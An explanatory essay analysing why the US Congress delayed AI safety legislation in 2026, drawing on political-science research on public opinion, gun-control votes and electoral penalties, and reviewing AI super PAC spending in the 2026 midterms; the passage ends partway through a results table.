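In September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, a group of House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking him to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. They cited bills already in the House on testing, shutdown requirements and cooperation between companies on safety, according to *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva. Johnson replied that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China. President Trump called the effort to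 limit AI a "conspiracy". By September 18, the House had gone home until after the midterms, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem had wide attention and some proposals existed, but the political conditions were missing because the people who controlled the House schedule and the veto did not want a law. The proposals were also less ready than they looked. The Democrats' letter listed several bills that still needed debate and amendment, and supporters had not settled on one that could pass quickly.

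Congress can move fast when its leaders agree that they face an emergency. AP cites the 2008 economic rescue and the COVID-19 response, when presidents worked with a chamber controlled by the other party. Senator Mark Warner told AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Both emergencies were already hurting people across the country, while the AI companies were warning about future harm.

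### Do leaders shape the opinion they respond to?

Public opinion may put less pressure on politicians than it seems to, because there is good evidence that politicians can change what voters think. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who wrote to constituents about issues on which they disagreed. Constituents who received a letter moved significantly toward their legislator's position, compared with those who received none. A legislator who worries that voters will dislike a vote on AI could try explaining it to them.

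Party leaders can also change voters' opinions. In January 2017, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and told others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. A match between opinion and policy is therefore hard to interpret, because voters may have followed the politicians.

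Republicans haven't followed Trump in this way on AI so far, and in September 2026 a majority still thought it was developing too fast. Many of them may not have heard his position, since AI was rarely a prominent issue before that month, or they may have heard different views from Hawley and Steve Bannon. If the first explanation is right, Republican concern should fall as Trump's opposition becomes better known.

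Leaders probably have more room to shape opinion on the details of AI policy than on whether there should be rules at all. In the AI Policy Institute's two polls from 2026, opinion moved much more on obscure policies than on that basic question. Most voters already think AI needs rules, and a legislator who told them otherwise would meet much more resistance than one who called a weak testing bill strong, because few voters know enough about testing to disagree.

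## How much public support makes delay costly?

Political scientists have looked for a level of public support that forces politicians to act, but have found none that holds across issues. Fewer than half of the policy changes that 80% of Americans supported in surveys from 1981 to 2002 happened within four years. Background checks on all gun sales have had at least 80% support for more than a decade, but Congress still does not require them.

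### Graham's bands of support

Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, tried to link specific levels of public support to political effects. He collected more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 and compared them with what American governments did about four nuclear arms control proposals between 1945 and 1980. He concluded that each ten-point band of support had a different effect.

| Public support | Graham's name for it | Effect on policy |
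|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences decision-makers |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can ignore it, but opponents can then use it against him |
| 60–69% | Consensus | Influences policy even when powerful agencies object |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Gets the government to act and deters opponents from challenging the decision |
| 80% or more | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps away all political opposition |

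There are good reasons to doubt that these bands apply to every issue. If they did, a poll in which 80% of voters wanted AI safety rules would mean that opposition in Congress was about to collapse.

Graham drew the line for consensus at around two-thirds mainly because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. But support from two-thirds of the public doesn't guarantee votes from two-thirds of senators, since many senators could represent divided states or hear mostly from opponents. An AI bill also has to meet different requirements than a treaty, including a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

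He had only four cases, and their results were mixed. All four proposals reached the president's agenda. The proposal for international control of atomic energy never led to an agreement with the Soviet Union, while the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was negotiated and implemented. The first round of strategic arms talks, SALT I, produced a treaty on missile defense that the two countries only partly carried out. The Senate never ratified the treaty from the second round, SALT II.

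Graham's account of the test ban suggests that a large majority can have less effect than its size implies. Campaigners in the late 1950s talked mainly about radioactive fallout and called for a pause in testing, which had little public support. He argues that this obscured the strong support for a test ban agreement with the Soviet Union. He partly blames this strategy for President Kennedy getting only a limited treaty, which still allowed underground tests. In the 1969 debate over missile defense, many members of Congress believed the public opposed the system, although more people supported it than opposed it. Besides the level of support, Graham lists activists' understanding of public opinion and their skill in communicating as influences.

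The bands are also narrow compared with the errors in polls. When Graham compared questions with different wording, he counted a change in opinion as real only if it reached around 10 points, the width of a whole band. Support for AI regulation ranges from about 55% on tough questions to more than 80% on favorable ones. The same public could fall into any of his top four bands, depending on which poll a legislator read.

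A recent arms-control case does not fit the top band well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without causing a political crisis for anyone in Washington. Yet NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* describes a YouGov poll in which 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, supported limits on the two arsenals. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned the poll with another group. The case is an imperfect test of Graham's theory because the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and any new limits needed Russia's agreement.

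### Majorities in the states

The 50 state legislatures decide on many of the same policies, so they provide far more cases than arms control does. Researchers use these cases to study responsiveness, the degree to which policy moves when opinion moves, and congruence, whether the policy in force matches what the majority wants. Suppose 55% of people in one state and 75% in another want mandatory AI safety tests, and only the second state requires them. Policy is responsive, because the state with more support has the law, but it is not congruent in the first state.

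Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that state policy responds to public opinion but often doesn't match the majority's view. In *Gay Rights in the States* (2009), they estimated support in every state for eight policies, such as civil unions and bans on discrimination. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, but for some policies even a clear supermajority did not seem to be enough. By their estimates, most people in every state favored banning job discrimination against gay people, yet fewer than half the states had banned it. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), they extended the analysis to 39 policies on subjects including abortion, education and health care, and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

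The majority a policy needs therefore varies, partly with salience. Lax and Phillips found that opinion had a stronger influence on policies that got more attention. A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, looked at seven prominent policies on health care and immigration. It confirmed that state policies often differ from what majorities want, but found that the match improved somewhat over time. Accounting for a state's earlier policy, the study also found that states were more likely to move toward the majority's position when the majority was more lopsided.

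Larger majorities do help, but these comparisons can't show how much of the effect comes from legislators' fear of losing votes. A state where 75% of people want a policy will elect more legislators who want it themselves, and they may pass it without feeling pressure.

Individual legislators side with their districts somewhat more often than state policies match majority opinion. Matsusaka (2025) cites several studies in which specific policies matched majority preferences only about half the time. In the working-paper version, Matsusaka (2024) examined 32 laws in nine states that citizens had forced onto the ballot by petition. Across 4,094 votes on these laws, legislators voted the same way as their own districts 66% of the time. This is a more demanding comparison than one with polls, because people were deciding whether to keep an actual law, usually after a campaign. However, the laws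 were unusual, since each had angered enough people to fill a petition.

According to the Niskanen Center's *How Voters Judge Congress*, about 65% of House votes on a set of prominent issues matched opinion in the member's district. The share was 71% for Democrats and 57% for Republicans. If voters regularly punished members for voting against district opinion, Republicans should have suffered more than Democrats, but they did not seem to.

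### How often 80% support succeeds

The best-known national figures come from the political scientist Martin Gilens. He took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the federal government adopted each one within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page reported that the government adopted about 30% of changes with narrow majority support and about 43% of those with 80% support.

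The chance of adoption doesn't jump at any point between those two figures. Roughly 30 more points of public support went with a 13-point higher chance of adoption. On this pattern, an advocate who raised support for an AI law from 70% to 80% could expect to improve its chances by about four points. This assumes that the extra support causes the improvement, which the figures can't establish.

The number of veto points in Congress helps explain why support from half the public is not enough. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) would expect these veto points to push the tipping point for public support well above 50%. But he adds that a proposal backed by powerful interest groups may need only modest public support, and may pass unless the public overwhelmingly opposes it. An AI bill that the largest companies want could therefore have a much lower tipping point than one they oppose,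 even if both polled equally well.

Gilens and Page became famous for a different claim, that the preferences of middle-income Americans appeared to have almost no independent influence on policy after controlling for those of interest groups and people near the top of the income scale. Many journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

Several political scientists have challenged that conclusion. Peter Enns replied in 2015 that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want similar things, so a government that followed only the affluent would still give the middle roughly what it wanted. Omar Bashir objected that it is hard to separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so alike, and that the statistical model explained little of the variation in which policies passed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher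 Wlezien found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

Gilens replied to Enns that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it too is not the same as having influence. That seems right as a point about democracy, although a 53–47 split is weak evidence that the rich dominate. But the dispute is about whose opinions matter, so it doesn't affect the 43% figure. Even when Americans of all incomes agree on a change, as they mostly do on AI safety tests, their agreement doesn't make a law likely.

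The 43% figure may not apply directly to AI. The surveys are more than 20 years old, and Congress has become more divided since. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals that are already in the news, which may have a better chance of passing than an average bill. And many of the questions mentioned no cost, so some of the 80% majorities might have been smaller if people had heard the case against the proposals.

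### Gun background checks

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls soon found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. Licensed dealers already had to run checks, but many private sellers did not. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending the requirement to sales at gun shows and over the internet, while exempting most sales between friends and relatives.

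On April 17, 2013, the proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Four Republicans voted for it, and four Democrats from conservative states voted against it. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the plan but voted no so that he could bring it up again.

The public reacted more mildly than polls on background checks would have suggested. A few days after the Senate rejected gun control legislation that included the checks, Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about the vote. 47% were disappointed or angry, including only 15% who were angry, while 39% were relieved or very happy. Many people who had told pollsters they wanted background checks must have been indifferent to the defeat or pleased by it. Some may have distrusted the rest of the legislation, or the president who supported it.

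Senators voted on the Manchin–Toomey plan again in December 2015, a day after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. This time it got 48 votes, even though public support had hardly changed. Republicans had gained nine Senate seats in the 2014 elections, and most of the new senators opposed the plan.

Ballot measures offered a way around Congress, but in 2016 Maine's measure on gun background checks narrowly failed and Nevada's barely passed. Both received far less support than polls had found. Supporters spent far more than opponents in both states, so being outspent can't explain the gap. Voters had more to consider than poll respondents did, including whether the law would cover lending a rifle to a friend. Gun owners also had a strong reason to turn out.

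Nevada's measure faced another veto point after it passed. It required sellers to have the FBI run background checks, but the FBI declined, and the state's attorney general said that nobody could enforce the law. Private gun sales continued without checks until the legislature passed a new version in 2019, after Democrats had won the governorship.

In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after another gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days after the Uvalde shooting. The Senate had passed it 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor. The law tightened background checks on buyers under 21, clarified which sellers need a dealer's license and therefore have to run checks, and funded mental health programs. It did not require checks on all private sales,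 the policy that had very high public support.

Public support was about equally high in 2013 and 2022, so it can't explain why Congress acted only the second time. In 2022, negotiators left out of the bill what gun owners' groups most disliked. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported this bill after opposing the earlier one. Most of the 15 Republicans also had little to fear from voters in the near future, since only two of them, Lisa Murkowski and Todd Young, were running for re-election that year and four others were retiring.

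Like gun background checks, AI safety rules have broad support across parties and a smaller group of committed opponents. But gun rights groups have millions of members who vote, while the main opponents of AI regulation are companies, investors and politicians with few such followers. Their influence comes from money and expertise, so they may be better at changing the details of a bill than at convincing legislators that supporting it would lose them thousands of votes.

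### When a vote costs a seat

Legislators can lose votes because of how they vote in Congress. *Out of Step, Out of Office* (2002), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan, examined House elections from 1956 to 1996. After adjusting for the district's politics, campaign spending and challenger quality, it found that members did worse the more loyally they voted with their party. Moving from the middle of the party to its extreme lowered an incumbent's vote share by 1 to 3 percentage points. Members in safe seats were also more likely to lose when they voted this way.

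That penalty was for a whole voting record, and it may have shrunk. Wilkins extended the analysis in 2012 and found that the reward for moderation had fallen close to zero over the previous decade. Other researchers dispute how much it has fallen for incumbents. If voters barely react to hundreds of votes, a single vote on AI would usually have very little effect.

A single widely known vote can matter a great deal at the next election. House Democrats passed President Obama's health care law in March 2010 and lost 63 seats that November. *One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues, 2012) compared Democrats who voted for the law with similar Democrats, in similar districts, who voted against it. Supporting the law lost Democrats an average of 4.5% of the vote, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. The data included more than 28,000 voters in about 230 districts.

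The loss came largely from how voters saw their representative. They considered Democrats who had supported the law more liberal than those who had not, even after the researchers controlled for the rest of each member's voting record. Voters who felt politically further from their representative then became less likely to support them. A vote on AI might work similarly. A representative who blocked safety tests could come to be seen as favoring technology companies in general, and lose voters who had no opinion on the tests themselves.

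Nyhan and colleagues then simulated an election in which every Democrat in a competitive district had voted against the law. Democrats kept an average of 25 more seats and had a 62% chance of holding the House. The researchers warned that so many Democratic votes against the law might have defeated it, and that voters could then have punished the party for failing. Donors and activists might also have given up. The simulation leaves out these effects, so 25 seats is probably an overestimate of what Democrats could have saved.

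Other prominent votes had smaller effects. *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, gave early estimates of the loss: 2.8% for supporting the economic stimulus and 2.1% for supporting a cap-and-trade system to limit greenhouse gases. The 2008 vote to rescue the banks made no clear difference in 2010, although Nyhan and colleagues cite research suggesting that it had hurt Democrats in the election five weeks after the vote. By 2010, voters may have forgotten the bank rescue or been angry about newer issues.

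House Democrats apparently lost votes for supporting the cap-and-trade bill, which never became law because the Senate did not pass it. Members who remember this have good reason to avoid a vote on any disputed bill until they know it can pass the other chamber.

There is little evidence that voters punish representatives over less famous issues. LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* matched more than 30,000 survey respondents to their representatives' votes. Respondents' views on allowing openly gay people to serve in the military, and whether their representative shared those views, had little to do with whether they voted to re-elect that representative. The same was true of most of the other votes, and the health care law was the one exception.

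Most of these cases also involve legislators who acted rather than delayed. Democrats lost votes in 2010 because they had acted on divisive bills, and a legislator might conclude that doing nothing is safe. The nearest thing to evidence about popular measures is research on crime votes cited by Nyhan and colleagues. It found that Democrats who cast "tough on crime" votes did significantly better in the elections of 1994, 1996 and 1998 than those who voted the other way. The issue had broad support at the time, and public concern about crime was at its highest in recent history.

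Individual defeats can't settle the question, because many things affect each one. Four Democratic senators from states that Obama had lost ran for re-election in 2014, and all four were defeated. Mark Pryor and Mark Begich had voted against the background checks, while Mary Landrieu and Kay Hagan had voted for them.

### A simple model of the cost of delay

The likely cost of delay can be written as a short formula. For a legislator who has done nothing about a bill, the change in her margin against a challenger is roughly

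Loss in margin ≈ 2 × k × (s₁m₁ − s₂m₂)

Here k is the share of voters who know her record on the bill. Among all voters, s₁ is the share who want the bill and weigh it heavily, and s₂ is the share who oppose it and weigh it heavily. Because of the delay, a share m₁ of the first group would switch to the challenger, and a share m₂ of the second group would switch to her. The 2 is there because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

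The inputs that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose 30% of voters know her record (k = 0.3), 10% of the supporters who care most would switch (m₁ = 0.1), and no opponents would. If 1% of voters care most, which is about the share who name technology to Gallup, the loss is

2 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0006

or 0.06 percentage points. In a House district with 300,000 voters, that is 180 votes. If s₁ is 0.23, the share of voters who told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were crucial to their vote, the loss is 1.4 points, or about 4,100 votes.

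A loss of 0.06 points would almost never decide an election, but a loss of 1.4 points sometimes would. In 2016, Senator Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who had voted against the background checks, lost by 1,017 votes out of about 740,000, or 0.14 points. With the same k and m₁, that vote would have been enough to lose her the seat if only 2.3% of voters cared most about the checks. This doesn't show that it was the reason she lost, since almost any issue could have decided a race that close.

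The larger estimate, 1.4 points, is also less reliable. Many of the voters in the 23% were thinking of data centers, and many others were already going to vote against the incumbent. Leeper and Robison found that issue importance hardly affects votes, which suggests m₁ could be well below 0.1. If it were 0.02, the loss would fall to about 0.3 points.

Opponents can cancel out a much larger group of supporters. Suppose 5% of voters want the bill and weigh it heavily, and 10% of them would switch. Another 2% oppose it as strongly, and 30% of them would switch. The bracket is then 0.005 − 0.006 = −0.001, so the legislator gains 0.06 points by delaying. Gun policy may work like this in some states. It's less clear that AI does, since few voters seem to care intensely about keeping it unregulated.

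Polls usually report total support for the bill, which does not appear in the formula. It matters only because it limits how many voters can be strong opponents. If 80% of voters support a bill, at most 20% can strongly oppose it. The model also leaves out donations, volunteers and primary elections. A primary may attract only a fifth as many voters as a general election, so the same few hundred committed people would be a much larger share of its voters.

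### Why delay is cheaper than opposition

A legislator who votes against a popular bill creates a record that a challenger can use in an advertisement. If the bill never comes to a vote, the challenger has to explain what the legislator failed to do, which committee had the bill, and why she had the power to advance it, and few voters will follow that explanation. In the model, k might then fall from 0.3 to 0.05, which would reduce the loss from 1.4 points to about 0.2, even with 23% of voters weighing the issue heavily.

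R. Kent Weaver, in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than getting credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One method he described is keeping a difficult subject off the agenda. A strict AI law would impose immediate losses on identifiable companies and perhaps their workers. Most of its benefits would be accidents that didn't happen, which are hard to campaign on.

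Delay also divides responsibility among many people. The 1994 federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles was due to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Polls in 2004 found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep it, and President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal. In March, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a larger gun bill, then rejected the whole bill 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote. When the ban expired that September, Bush could say Congress had sent him nothing to sign, senators could point to their vote in March, and House members had no vote to defend.

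Similarly, a committee chair who does not schedule a bill may be protecting members of her party from having to vote on it, and her district may be so safe that the blame would not threaten her reelection.

Another advantage of delay is that it looks temporary. A legislator can reasonably say that AI needs further study, because the technology changes quickly and a badly written law could do harm. Voters can't easily tell whether a legislator needs more time or hopes they will forget the issue, and they have little reason to try as long as nothing has gone badly wrong.

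### What makes delay more expensive

A recorded vote raises k, and sometimes just the threat of one does. In 2025, House leaders spent months avoiding a vote on a bill to release government files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Its supporters turned to a discharge petition, which can force a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it. The signatures are public, so anyone could see who had not signed. The petition got its last signature on November 12, and six days later the House passed the bill by 427 to 1, with votes from members who had been willing to let it wait.

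President Trump had dropped his opposition two days before that vote, which made it much easier for Republicans to vote yes. The bill also cost no industry any money. An AI safety bill forced to the floor by a petition would probably lose more votes, but members would at least have to vote on it.

A forced vote can hurt the members who vote no and still set a bill back. In the weeks after the Senate blocked expanded background checks for gun buyers in 2013, Public Policy Polling, a firm that works mainly for Democrats, found lower approval ratings for several senators who had voted no, including Ayotte and Jeff Flake of Arizona. But the vote also showed that the plan lacked the 60 votes it needed, and the Senate did not vote on it again until December 2015. Advocates gain most from a roll call when members are afraid to vote no.

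Which side a deadline helps depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. The expiry date on the rifle ban helped its opponents, who only had to wait. A government funding deadline puts pressure on Congress to act, because agencies close if the bill doesn't pass and the public notices. Legislators therefore try to attach other measures to bills that have to pass. A deadline would help supporters of AI rules only if the companies couldn't get something they wanted, such as federal preemption of state laws, unless Congress passed the rules too.

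Named incidents make delay easier to see. After Uvalde, people could count the days and name the town, the victims and the senators who were negotiating. Before an incident, a legislator weighs a law's certain drawbacks against a harm that may never happen. Afterwards, a challenger can say that a specific bill was still in committee when people died.

An incident's effect depends on whether it involves the problem the bill addresses. A death linked to a chatbot would make it harder to delay a bill on chatbots and children, but would add much less pressure to pass one on testing advanced models. Even after a relevant incident, advocates need a bill that enough legislators can accept. Sandy Hook was one of the worst school shootings in American history, and the bill that followed it failed.

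Interest groups can raise k without waiting for an accident. They can publish lists of who has co-sponsored a bill, score members on whether they asked for a hearing, or pay for advertisements about a committee chair. These tactics are meant to create a record of inaction. How well they work is uncertain, because most studies of accountability use roll-call votes, which are much easier to count than inaction.

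### Can a single percentage serve as a threshold?

These studies don't identify a level of public support at which delay becomes politically dangerous for a legislator. Graham's 80% threshold fits some arms-control decisions but not background checks. In Gilens and Page's data, the chance that a policy is adopted rises slowly with public support, without a sudden jump. The level of support a bill needs can also change when an interest group switches sides or another party wins the Senate, even if public opinion on the bill stays the same.

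High public support may matter most because it makes voting yes safer. Democrats lost votes over the health care law partly because so many voters disliked it. If 75% of a district still supports an AI bill after hearing the arguments against it, a member who votes for it has less reason to expect to lose votes over it. The lower risk helps a legislator who already wants to act, but it doesn't give one who would rather wait any reason to hurry.

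If 30% of voters know a legislator's record, about 3.3% of the electorate would have to be ready to switch their votes over a delay for it to reduce her margin by two points. That figure is net of any opponents of the bill who would switch the other way. There could be enough of these voters in a district where 55% support the bill and too few in one where 90% do. Polls on AI have rarely tried to count them.

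## Did AI decide any elections in 2026?

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, and many of them had campaigned against data centers or AI companies. There is no good evidence that AI alone decided any of these races. But several politicians changed their positions on AI before election day, which suggests they expected to lose votes over their old ones.

AI could have changed an election result in two ways. Voters might have chosen a candidate because of her position on AI, or AI investors might have paid for enough advertising to change who won. People often confuse the two, although most of the investors' advertising was not about AI.

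### Two networks of donors

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

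Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reported. Anthropic donated on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

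Although the two sides are rivals, both support some rules, including protections for children online, and they differ most over whether federal law should preempt state law, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to a Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The networks' own totals probably include state campaigns and issue advertising.

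Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant leaving AI out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). One of its first ads called Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was to "American technology investment", according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). An ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Any votes won by ads like these don't show what voters thought of the candidate's position on AI.

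### Why win rates say little

NDTV Profit reported in an early count that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed had won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of the 17 Public First backed. Two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so its total could have risen to 43.

Neither record shows that the money helped. If a group's spending has no effect, its expected number of wins is the sum of the chances its candidates already had. Suppose that 40 of 48 candidates are in safe seats, with a 98% chance each, and the other eight are in even races. The group should expect

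40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2 wins

or 90%. A group with five candidates in safe seats and 12 in even races should expect about 11 wins out of 17, or 64%. Both invented groups do about as well as the real networks, without changing a single vote.

Leading the Future favored safe seats in the general election. According to HR NEWS, in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, it had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, with 31%, or about $2.3 million, going to competitive ones. Spending on safe seats can greatly inflate a group's win rate, as it did for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, whose methods Leading the Future copied. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Backing sure winners doesn't show that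 a group can defeat candidates, though it may still make members of Congress more willing to listen to the group.

The crypto and AI industries did badly in competitive general election races. By the morning after the election, 12 such races with crypto or AI money had a declared winner, and the side with that money had lost nine, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Four more were too close to call. Republicans with industry backing later lost at least two of those, Bill Huizenga's in Michigan and Aaron Flint's in Montana. Most of the money in these races came from crypto, so the results are better evidence about crypto spending than about AI spending.

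Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often don't know the candidates. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Flint won his primary by 30 points after Leading the Future advertised for him. His opponent, Al Olszewski, told the Los Angeles Times that no grassroots candidate could compete with that kind of money. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, so the ads may have added little.

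### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other committees that favor regulation brought the total spent supporting him to about $19 million (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

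Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, HR NEWS reported.

Leading the Future can claim this as a success, but the attack may have helped Bores. He was far from the front of the field when the group made him its first target, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). On the eve of the vote, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (KIOS, 2026) judged that the ads on both sides had mainly raised his profile. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

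The four-point gap was small enough that $8 million of attacks could have decided the race. But if Leading the Future had not attacked Bores, his supporters would probably not have spent $19 million on him, so nobody can say how he would have done in a race without AI money.

The result also didn't deprive Congress of a supporter of AI regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he pledged to pursue much the same rules as Bores. Voters who cared about the issue had two acceptable candidates, so their choice is weak evidence of how much it mattered.

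Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Here it signaled that politicians who write AI laws attract millions of dollars in attacks and millions in support. The signal weakened when some donors on the industry's side pulled back. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

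### The main contests in November

Two candidates who had written state AI legislation won seats in the House with Public First's help. One was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California AI bill that was vetoed. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. San Francisco would almost certainly have elected a Democrat anyway, so his victory matters more for what he may do in Congress than as evidence about voters.

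Manny Rutinel of Colorado is a better test because he beat a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in a competitive district. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, he made his work on state AI law central to his campaign. His win shows that a candidate can campaign on regulating AI and win a swing seat, but the issue may not have decided the race. Evans had won by less than one point in 2024, so an ordinary midterm swing would have been enough to defeat him.

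In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham was already struggling, and donors who back candidates in that position will have a poor record even if their ads work.

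Graham got 46.5% of the vote, so she lost by at most seven points. The largest effect estimated with the simple model of delay was a loss of 1.4 points, assuming that 23% of voters weighed AI and data centers heavily. The effect of data centers would have had to be about five times as large to cause her defeat.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, who had voted for tax breaks for data center developers. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee had no reason to exaggerate this in public, so its warning is better evidence than the claims environmental groups made after the election. But Brown was a well-known former senator who had lost his seat by less than four points in 2024, a much better year for Republicans. He also won despite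 $64 million of crypto money on the other side.

The Texas governor's race had the clearest argument about data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent, had said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new data center permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". Hinojosa, who promised a real moratorium, won the election.

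Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly. But he told Nazzaro and Frazin the margin was too large for him to say Abbott would have won.

### Politicians who moved before the vote

Election results are a poor guide to what politicians feared, because politicians who are worried about an issue change their positions before the vote. Several Republicans turned against data centers before the election, including Abbott and Ken Paxton, who lost the Texas Senate race. In August, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that candidates in both parties were increasingly running ads against data centers.

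Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, but he came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed. He apparently thought offending voters or other Florida Republicans was riskier than offending a large donor. The state's departing Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also pushed for state rules, so Donalds may have been following his party in Florida as much as public opinion.

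These reversals are better evidence than speeches that politicians expected to lose votes over AI, because Abbott gave up a policy he had promoted and Donalds disappointed a group that had paid for his ads. They don't show that either man would actually have lost votes, since politicians often misjudge their voters.

Candidates' changes of position also make the effect of AI on the election harder to measure. Suppose that supporting data centers would have reduced a candidate's vote by three points, and that dropping that support in time limited the loss to one point. A comparison of votes would show only the one-point loss, even though the issue was serious enough to change the candidate's policy. It would also miss the effect on candidates who never supported data centers because they expected to lose votes.

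Few of these politicians responded to fears of catastrophe. Abbott and Paxton changed their positions only on where companies may build. Donalds's change is more relevant to safety laws, but it concerned who should make the rules.

### Was it AI, or a bad year for Republicans?

Republicans had other reasons to lose besides AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The same article reports that the Senate Leadership Fund, the Republicans' main Senate super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races.

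If voters punished ties to the AI industry, candidates helped by Leading the Future should have done worse than candidates helped by Public First. Seven candidates in competitive November races had help from one of the two networks, sometimes only in the primary. White, Miller and colleagues reported the results, as did the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

| Candidate | Party | Help from | Result |
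|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
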